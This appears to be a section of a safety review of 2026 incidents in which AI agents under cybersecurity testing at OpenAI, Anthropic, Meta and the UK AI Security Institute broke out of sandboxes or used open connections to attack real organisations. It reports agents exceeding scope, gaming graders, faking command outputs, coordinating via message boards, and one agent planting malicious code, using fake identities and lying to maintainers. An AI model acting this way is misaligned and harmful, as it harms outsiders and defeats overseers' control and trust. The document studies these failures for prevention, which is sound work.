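| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which model was behind it. |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate. |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face and made the connection public. |

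The restart on 7 July was effectively a launch gate. OpenAI had blocked the route to administrator rights, withdrawn a password that the agents shared and restricted what they could ask the service to do. These repairs closed only the routes that the agents had already used. The agents still had the same reasons for attacking the service, so they looked for other routes. They were back on the internet about three hours after the start of the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined.

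According to OpenAI's summary of the case, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of the July response weren't aware of the message board or its significance. They could have known more, because one team had seen agents using a board in late May, and the staff who handled the June alert had also traced the activity to one. OpenAI concedes that some early signs should have prompted an earlier response.

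A restart checklist could have required staff to find out whether anyone in the company had seen agents do this before, and what the agents were trying to achieve. Answering would have meant contacting the team that saw the problem in May. The restart would have passed a checklist that required only a fix for the known flaw.

### What the agents did

The agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in the shared package service. Once online, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran their own commands on 41 of its live servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other internal data. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

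Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company locked the agents out on 13 July.

According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands, so the team ran an openly available Chinese model on its own computers instead. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

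Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling. The reviewers used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, and they warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents.

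Many agents recognised that they were exceeding their task. One reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but then weighed that against its goal. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Still, more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. When OpenAI (2026) first described the incident in July, it wrote that the models had been trying to get the test's solutions. But within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their records to see whether they had used the intended weakness.

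OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores. This was also a fault in the test, which would have counted cheating as skill. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks, which would be at least 270, are impossible by the intended route. Yet OpenAI's models had left only 198 unsolved. Either the estimate is too high or models had already passed some tasks in other ways.

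The agents also faked the results of commands. Wijk and colleagues found at least one fake result in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, though the fakes they found were small trials. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if the reviewers worked from different records, but neither document explains the difference. A company that relies on an agent's logs should keep at least one copy that the agent can't alter.

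### Impossible tasks and rewarded shortcuts

The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others.

An agent that can't solve its task and won't give up will eventually run out of legitimate things to try. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The May incidents had also begun with tasks that were accidentally impossible because a file was missing or the agent had no internet access.

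Companies can accidentally give an agent an impossible task, such as issuing the credit when no tool allows it. The agent then needs an acceptable way to stop, such as passing the case to a person. Sandbox tests should include cases like this and count a handover as a success. OpenAI now trains its models to report broken tasks, ask for clarification or stop.

Training had also rewarded agents for getting around the limits of their exercises. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the page had no way to set one. The agent gained control of the underlying system and changed the time there, and training rewarded that too. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during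 a training run that contributed to the research model.

These findings make it likely that training contributed to the attack, but they do not show how much. OpenAI searched its training records afterwards, using monitors it had improved with this incident in mind. It does not report training the same model without the rewarded shortcuts for comparison. The research model had also been in training while agents were using the earlier message board and reaching the internet, so gaps in the training sandbox may have taught it what to look for in the test.

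OpenAI had monitors that read models' chains of thought, but it didn't run them on these tests. It believes its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But catching this incident is easier than catching the next one, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, which did not happen on 27 June.

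### The production harness comparison

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test to measure how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It ran the test once with the simple instructions it uses for research models and again with the harness and instructions from a released product. The tendency to attack could be more than 100 times lower with the product's setup.

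This is good news for people who use that product. The effect is far larger than those Gringras measured for question-answering. The production set-up also has other protections. OpenAI ran its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, on some records of the attack. In these preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

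However, OpenAI calls the harness result preliminary and gives neither the original rate nor the number of runs. Its summary refers to the ChatGPT harness, while the technical report mentions ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. "Can drop" may describe the best result, not the typical one. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and by late July it had locked away the research model that led the attack.

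The missing rates matter because a hundredfold reduction can leave very different risks, depending on the starting rate. Suppose 5% of agents attack the infrastructure with the simple instructions and 0.05% do so with the production harness. Among 20,000 agents, ten would still attack with the harness, compared with 1,000 with the simple instructions. By the 3/n rule, a company would need about 6,000 runs without an attack to show that the rate with the harness is no higher than 0.05%.

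Ten attackers could also recruit others. In July, one agent started the main message board by asking for help, and hundreds ended up in the attack. A rate measured on agents working alone can't predict such recruitment. The production harness would presumably make agents less willing to join an attack too, but confirming that would require running the comparison on groups of agents.

The result also applies only to the harness OpenAI tested. The kitchenware shop would have to repeat the comparison with its own set-up and test what happens when someone shortens the instructions or switches off a review step to save money.

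If the production harness makes attacks 100 times less likely, removing it for the tests raised the risk by the same factor. OpenAI was right to remove safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but it should have compensated with tighter isolation and closer monitoring than it uses in production. Instead, it monitored these tests less closely than production use.

The comparison also means that the July attack is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT would do the same thing. Both kinds of test are needed, because testing without safeguards estimates what the model could do if they failed, while testing with safeguards estimates what customers are likely to see.

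### Two pauses and a second escape

OpenAI stopped using the research model on 25 July and announced a wider slowdown on 18 August. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the slowdown as a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. The attack was one reason for it, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. The case also had effects outside OpenAI, including Anthropic's review of its own security tests.

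OpenAI used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring. It also now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call team let the test continue.

On 20 September another research model reached the live internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web in a training exercise, but it found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models while it fixed the gap and tested for others. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

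The response was much faster than in July. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later. But it took two and a half hours to end the run. If the new 30-minute limit applied to this alert, that was five times the limit. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that the kill switch failed, which may explain some of the delay.

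For this training, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is acceptably safe. The safety case assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, though the second largely held. Writing the assumptions down didn't prevent the escape, but it made clear which part of the argument had failed.

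OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI admits that its own documents aren't yet as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI has published other cases. In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another case disclosed late, in which agents had turned a wiki into a message board. Because of such delays, a count of published incidents at any given time is likely to be too low.

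### The November rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets rules for research, staff use and customer release. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires safety cases, as well as one review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before its release.

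The ban on live internet access is the most useful of these rules because it removes something the agents had repeatedly found ways to reach, but it doesn't make a sandbox escape-proof. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that OpenAI's red-teaming agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. These include the main things the agents did in July. It is much better to find such holes in a deliberate test than in an incident, but OpenAI can't know how many remain.

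The 35-second limit starts counting only when somebody gives the order to stop, so it wouldn't have helped in June, when staff saw the activity and chose not to stop it. On 20 September it might have saved hours if a faulty kill switch caused the delay, but not if people were still deciding what to do.

The research model never left the research stage, so the review gates could have prevented the July attack only if they also applied to restarts. Reviewers would also have needed the observations from May. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who must be told about a warning, who can stop a run and who must approve a restart. These rules address the failure that came just before the attack.

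### Warning shot or faulty test

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions nobody directed. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar case to governments and argues for stronger safety and security standards across the industry.

The other reading is that OpenAI set up a dangerous test badly. It took models trained to be persistent, removed their safeguards, gave them impossible tasks and left them with a shared service and no chain-of-thought monitoring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, stresses that employees made safety decisions at every step, including how quickly to resume testing. This matters because a company can call an incident a warning shot and so present its own mistakes as a problem for the whole industry.

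OpenAI's technical report leans towards this second reading when it describes the attack as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events". That description is hard to accept, because the combination was no longer rare inside OpenAI by July, even if it may have been unexpected. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had deliberately trained the model to persist, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

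The faulty set-up only partly explains the attack. It gave the agents an opportunity and a reason to cheat, but many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead, while others in the same set-up refused. That difference comes from how the models weigh a goal against a boundary, and a better sandbox wouldn't change it.

In the September case, the agent's task was ordinary web search. It used its built-in search tool, tried and failed to reach search engines directly, and then found another way out. The consequences were much smaller than in July, but the behavior was similar. In both cases, when the permitted route didn't work, the agent looked for one that nobody had permitted. Because the September task didn't involve hacking, it is difficult to blame the July attack on ExploitGym alone.

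The set-up failure best explains why the agents reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI could have prevented it with measures it already understood. The incident is a warning about what could happen if another company makes the same mistakes with a model of similar ability. OpenAI expects openly available models to reach that level soon, and their users may have neither OpenAI's monitoring staff nor a partner like Hugging Face that notices the intrusion within days.

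## Anthropic's tests on a network wrongly left open

A mistake had left Anthropic's test network connected to the internet, and its agents attacked real organisations. They did not have to break out of a sandbox first, as OpenAI's agents did to reach Hugging Face.

Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity test runs two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July 2026, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had attacked real organisations, although Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access. By the time Anthropic published this account on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

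The review had missed some transcripts. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic found them in August while compiling material for METR, and that they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

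### Four attacks on real organisations

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Anthropic had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, as is usual in such tests. Each agent worked alone for 10 to 34 hours. The prompts said there was no internet access but didn't say which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it took the target to be | What it did | Did it stop? |
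|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Broke into the company's web application and copied user data; in one run it also deleted a user's account | No. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it carried on until the site stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published a malicious package in a public software registry, then used a leaked credential to enter a security company's database | No. The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
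| Internal research model | Practice systems for other competitors | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems | Yes, after it recognised a real company's name |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems set up for the exercise | Broke into an outside organisation's machine, collected passwords and read one person's personal information | No. It used up its budget of text |

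In three of the incidents, the agent had got stuck. Opus 4.7 made about 1,800 unsuccessful moves against its intended target before it found a real company with almost the same name. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 disabled its target by accident and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times to give up.

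Mythos 5 read in the exercise that an employee would regularly install a certain package, and found that no such package existed. Within its first 70 actions, while it still had other options, it decided to publish one. It wrote that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It spent most of the remaining 1,800 actions trying to publish its packages, and at one point looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the malicious package before the registry removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that scan new packages.

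Someone could have prevented all four incidents with a simple check, by trying to reach an outside address from every machine in the exercise and confirming that the connection failed. The prompt included the line "no internet access", but neither company had verified it.

### Meta's model and the same testing firm

Meta announced a similar incident on 5 August (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). According to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Meta, the model, Muse Spark 1.1, broke into an unnamed organisation during a capture-the-flag test after Irregular had failed to block internet access. The letter questions Meta's sandboxing, monitoring and rules for when to test a model with reduced safeguards.

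OpenAI (2026) says its models attacked a real website in the same environment. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from three developers had by then compromised outsiders while Irregular was testing them.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the later disclosures to the problem Anthropic had reported first. Irregular had invented a company name for one exercise without noticing that it matched a real web domain. It usually checks for such matches, but this domain was not well known. The explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident and probably Meta's, but not the other incidents Anthropic found, because those came from different exercises.

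Irregular argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, because the site was so poorly protected that most leading models could have broken into it. This is a fair point about capabilities, but it doesn't explain why the models attacked the site. Irregular's own account makes that behaviour harder to excuse, because the instructions gave the internal addresses where the agent should find its target, and in most runs the agents stayed inside the simulation.

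### Why six in 141,006 is not a breach rate

The July review found a breach in six of 141,006 runs, four by Opus 4.7 and one each by Mythos 5 and the research model. That is about 0.004%, or one run in 23,500. This low rate is almost no guide to how likely an agent is to attack a real organisation when it can.

The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic thought a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic hasn't published how many had a working connection, or in how many of those the agent couldn't reach or break into its target. Both conditions matter because an agent on a closed network can't attack anyone outside it, and an agent that finds the flag in the practice network has no reason to look elsewhere. Probably only a small share of the runs met both conditions. Six breaches would be a rate of 2% if there were 300 such runs, or 10% if there were 60.

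The number of breaches is uncertain too. Four of the six runs involved the same exercise and the same website, so they are not independent. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, but it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006. Dividing seven by the 481 million transcripts in the wider search would give a rate of one in 69 million, which is low mainly because most of those transcripts have nothing to do with hacking.

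When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That rate is based on an unusual set of runs.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". An alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, so they could reasonably have thought the real systems were part of a simulation. They had also pursued only their assigned task. The research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself, and Anthropic cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better.

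This explanation depended heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* pointed out this weakness, quoting earlier Anthropic research which found that reasoning models "very often hide their true thought processes".

Anthropic still believed that the incidents wouldn't have happened on a properly isolated network, but by 9 September it also saw two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic admits that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

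One experiment found that Mythos 5 could recognise real systems from the evidence it received, but mostly failed to do so during the task. Researchers showed the tool results from the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

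Researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after deciding to publish the package, it acknowledged this possibility up to 88% of the time. By the time it published the package, that share was close to zero, even though evidence that the internet was real had been accumulating.

### Rerunning Mythos 5 with clearer signs of reality

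The strongest evidence against the July account comes from reruns, in which researchers returned to a chosen point in the transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 had acted only because it thought the internet was fake, making the internet look more real should have held it back.

When the model was about to commit to its plan, clearer signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, made it more likely to write that the target might be real. It did so in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. But it went outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns either way. In one rerun, it wrote that the registry looked real, or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

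When researchers added a line saying that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with the upload by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated registry to use instead. Whether its victims were real therefore affected its behavior, but it stopped only when it had near-certain evidence that they were. Reasonable doubt that it was in a simulation should have been enough.

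Reruns are limited as evidence because they start in the middle of a long session, so the model sees its own earlier misconduct and may carry on with it. Anthropic measured this effect by inserting a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. An instruction given once at the start of a 30-hour task may therefore have little effect by the end.

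Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal state. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, one tool found signs that the model was representing those surroundings as real. Such tools can produce false information, and Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence.

The other two models that Anthropic studied in depth had different problems. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that it had permission. It made some contact with the company's site in about 69% of unedited reruns, and adding proof that the business was real made almost no difference. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and the remaining contact was mostly harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero.

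The research model looked best in July because it had stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. The July result may have been luck, so it can't show that newer models handle these situations better.

The research model did behave well when researchers added an instruction saying that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In reruns from the point where its target shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. An exit like this takes almost no effort to provide, but it has to work, as the eight failed attempts by the early Opus 4.6 show.

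### When a model thinks nothing is real

An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, but one that wrongly believes it is being tested can do real harm while treating its victims as part of the test.

Anthropic suggests that this habit may arise because models do much of their training in simulations, and so lean towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about one in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying its surroundings were fake. In one, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it was in a sandbox "anyway". It was right about the sandbox, and nobody lost any money. But a model that learns to behave this way in sandboxes could do real harm if it mistook a real system for one.

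This behaviour became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training consistently rewarded it. The company hasn't found a single root cause.

The kitchenware shop could create the same problem if its sandbox instructions tell the refund agent that all the customers are simulated, and someone copies those instructions into the live version. The agent could then use that statement to justify ignoring a real customer's privacy. It would be safer to leave the statement out and require the same conduct in both settings.

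### What the pre-release audits lacked

Anthropic audits its models' behaviour before every release, and it released two of the models involved, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The audits had found milder versions of both faults. In a business simulation, for example, Claude Fable 5 justified price-fixing to itself and engaged in it after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic says its audits did not indicate misalignment this severe.

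The audits had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its permitted scope. If an exercise has a permitted solution, the agent can succeed without going outside the scope. If everything in it is plainly fake, the agent never has to decide what to do when it is unsure whether the exercise is real.

Anthropic is also adding impossible tasks, tests with several agents and tests that run for thousands of turns. A test's length may matter as much as its content, because Opus 4.7 attacked the real company only after 1,800 actions, and a short audit would have ended while it was still behaving properly. Anthropic hadn't closely tracked biased reasoning or measured it across training runs until it analysed the incidents.

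In June, before Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran an outside test of the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The test measured what the model could do, so it didn't fill the gap. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but a model that can't do that can still break into a poorly protected website.

To see whether monitoring could have caught what the audits missed, Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts. One monitor, which reads a transcript after the event, including the model's chain of thought, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because, based on the model's claims, it also treated the events as simulated. When researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

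OpenAI's agents had written openly about what they were doing, but Mythos 5's reasoning defended its actions misleadingly. A company could run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review any transcript where the two results differ sharply. The monitor's failure also makes the wider search less reassuring, because Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and similar excuses could have misled it.

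Other safeguards did better. Anthropic built new blocking monitors to detect sandbox escapes, and they reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers that come with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents studied in depth, but they would have done so during the opening instructions, probably because those described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a legitimate test just as quickly, so they can't protect outsiders while a security test is running.

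### The replication

Anthropic simulated the situation to measure how common the behaviour is. The tested model gets a misconfigured capture-the-flag task on a realistic but fake internet, and can solve it only by going outside the stated scope. A second model, the auditor, creates the environment and actively tries to draw out bad behaviour. A run counts as severely harmful if the tested model fakes an identity, plants something malicious, deceives a person or breaks into an outsider's system.

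Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A second set of simulations gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of their sandbox.

| Model | Severe harm in the security exercise | Attempts to leave the sandbox in ordinary coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
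| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, as Anthropic stresses, but in the security exercise they did no better than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both of which had attacked real organisations (Opus 4.6 in an early version). The progress is clearer in ordinary coding work, which is closer to what most customers do. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to leave its sandbox in that work, but by Anthropic's own figures Sonnet 4.6 tried more often.

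Anthropic cautions that the auditor pushes the model towards misconduct, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. It also notes that nobody knows how often real users create an impossible task with unclear permissions. The results depend on how the auditor works, and Anthropic warns against using them to rank the models precisely.

The most serious difficulty is that the internet in these tests really was simulated. In every run with severe harm, the model had taken at least part of the situation to be fake. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but decided the people were bots or actors. A model that correctly spots a simulation and then attacks it has harmed nobody, so the 82% can't be read as the share of real situations in which Mythos 5 would attack. But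 the real incident shows that the same model can also wrongly conclude that at least part of a situation is fake.

Anthropic also recreated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of the eight models in the table carried it out. Researchers then tested a version of Opus 4.8 that they had deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in a task. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding shortcuts in training makes such attacks more likely. It also shows that the eight models didn't score zero merely because the test made the attack impossible.

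### The version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released

Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first did a few early alignment exercises. In some, a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. The second version skipped these exercises and lost reward for asking unnecessary questions.

Anthropic had reasons to prefer the second version, which was trained without the exercises. The company wasn't sure the exercises were any good, and there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly worse than the first on the alignment evaluations, but the gap was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs, and it scored about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. Anthropic released the second version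 as Mythos 5.

Anthropic is now reasonably confident that removing the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and gave it a broader set of alignment exercises. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's average score fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, trained from the same starting point, scored 4.1. But the broader set differs from the one Anthropic removed, so the experiment can't show how the first version would have behaved on an open network.

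The decision resembles OpenAI's release of the sycophantic GPT-4o, where favourable reactions from users outweighed a vague warning. Here the warning was a number small enough to dismiss as noise, but dismissing a safety result this way is risky. If a change to a model doubled its rate of misconduct from 5% to 10%, 100 test runs of each version would show a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. A result within the noise means that the test couldn't distinguish the versions, and a company can respond by running more tests before it chooses the version its staff prefer.

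More runs of the same evaluations might not have helped much, though, since none of them recreated the conditions of the incident. Anthropic's training lacked the exercises that teach the model to give up on impossible tasks, and its audits didn't include an impossible security task either.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

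METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet. Its closest published work is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report of August, so it doesn't check Anthropic's account of the four incidents against the transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

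Almost everything known about why the models behaved as they did therefore comes from the company that trained them. But outsiders can examine the worst case, the Mythos 5 run, because Anthropic has released the transcript.

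## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with internet access

In late July 2026, agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, tried to deceive and attack real people over the internet. AISI had given them internet access on purpose, whereas the agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a sandbox and Anthropic's had found a connection left open by mistake.

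### 122 runs on two practice networks

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff were comparing an existing cyber range with a new one. A cyber range is a practice network that imitates real computer systems, where an agent works alone on a capture-the-flag challenge. Staff ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in all. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems. That barrier held, and no agent tried to break through it.

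AISI wanted to know what a capable human attacker could achieve with these models. Such an attacker can download tools from the internet, so AISI let the agents do the same. For the same reason, it switched off the developers' filters against misuse for hacking.

In ten runs, agents took actions against outsiders that went beyond the test. AISI counted 19 of these.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
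|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside the test's limits far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts it had set up, and later agents did. CyberScoop reports that in the one GPT-5.6 Sol run, the model reused login tokens another agent had left behind. It also tried to use a server loaded with malicious code, but OpenAI says the attempt failed.

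The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence, because they had only about nine runs each on average.

### The attack on a public software project

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people rely on. It searched the web for terms related to its challenge and found a public project that it mistook for part of the exercise. It then proposed a change to the project's code that looked like a fix but contained malicious code.

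Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's outline of the run, which lasted about 34 hours. The agent used a second false identity to vouch for the code and emailed both of the project's maintainers from made-up senders. It also hid instructions for any AI coding tools that might read the project's pages. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it and had its second identity back up the denial. It planned to wait a few minutes between the two comments so that they would look unconnected. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then swapped in a new version of the malicious code while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake.

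A human maintainer rejected the change. A suspicious member of the public had opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent could briefly control that environment, but the isolation protected the rest of the person's computer.

AISI learned of the attack only because the agent had used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. General security monitoring picked up the Tor traffic on the morning of 28 July. Staff were reading the agent's records within minutes and had ended every run within an hour, but agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July. An agent that used only ordinary web traffic might have continued for longer.

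AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledges some limited effects. This is a narrow way of counting harm, since strangers spent time arguing with invented people and one of them ran malicious code that a government test had produced. AISI also calls the test a "controlled evaluation", which is hard to accept when the last barrier was a volunteer's suspicion. Elsewhere it concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

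### AISI's account of the causes

The challenge was hard, and in a number of runs AISI accidentally made it harder with a faulty prompt, which made the agent believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the permitted scope. As at OpenAI and Anthropic, an apparently impossible task seems to have led agents to try forbidden routes. But this can't be the whole cause, because some agents tried them even when they had all the instructions they needed.

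AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It hadn't forbidden them to deceive people or use the open internet for attacks, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. It had no monitoring designed to follow this test in real time.

The most avoidable cause was that AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and, as it admits, didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It already had detailed network controls in all its evaluations except the cyber ranges, where an agent's job is to break into systems.

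AISI had new reasons to reconsider its tests. On 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, it published a study that found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. OpenAI revealed the same day that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and two days later Anthropic stopped its own cybersecurity tests. AISI continued its tests until the alarm on 28 July.

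### How an open route can spoil the result

A sealed test may understate what an agent can do, because the agent may fail only for lack of a common tool that is missing from the sandbox but that a criminal could easily get. This is the best argument for AISI's original design. But a test with an open connection can overstate the agent's ability, because the agent may find the answers online.

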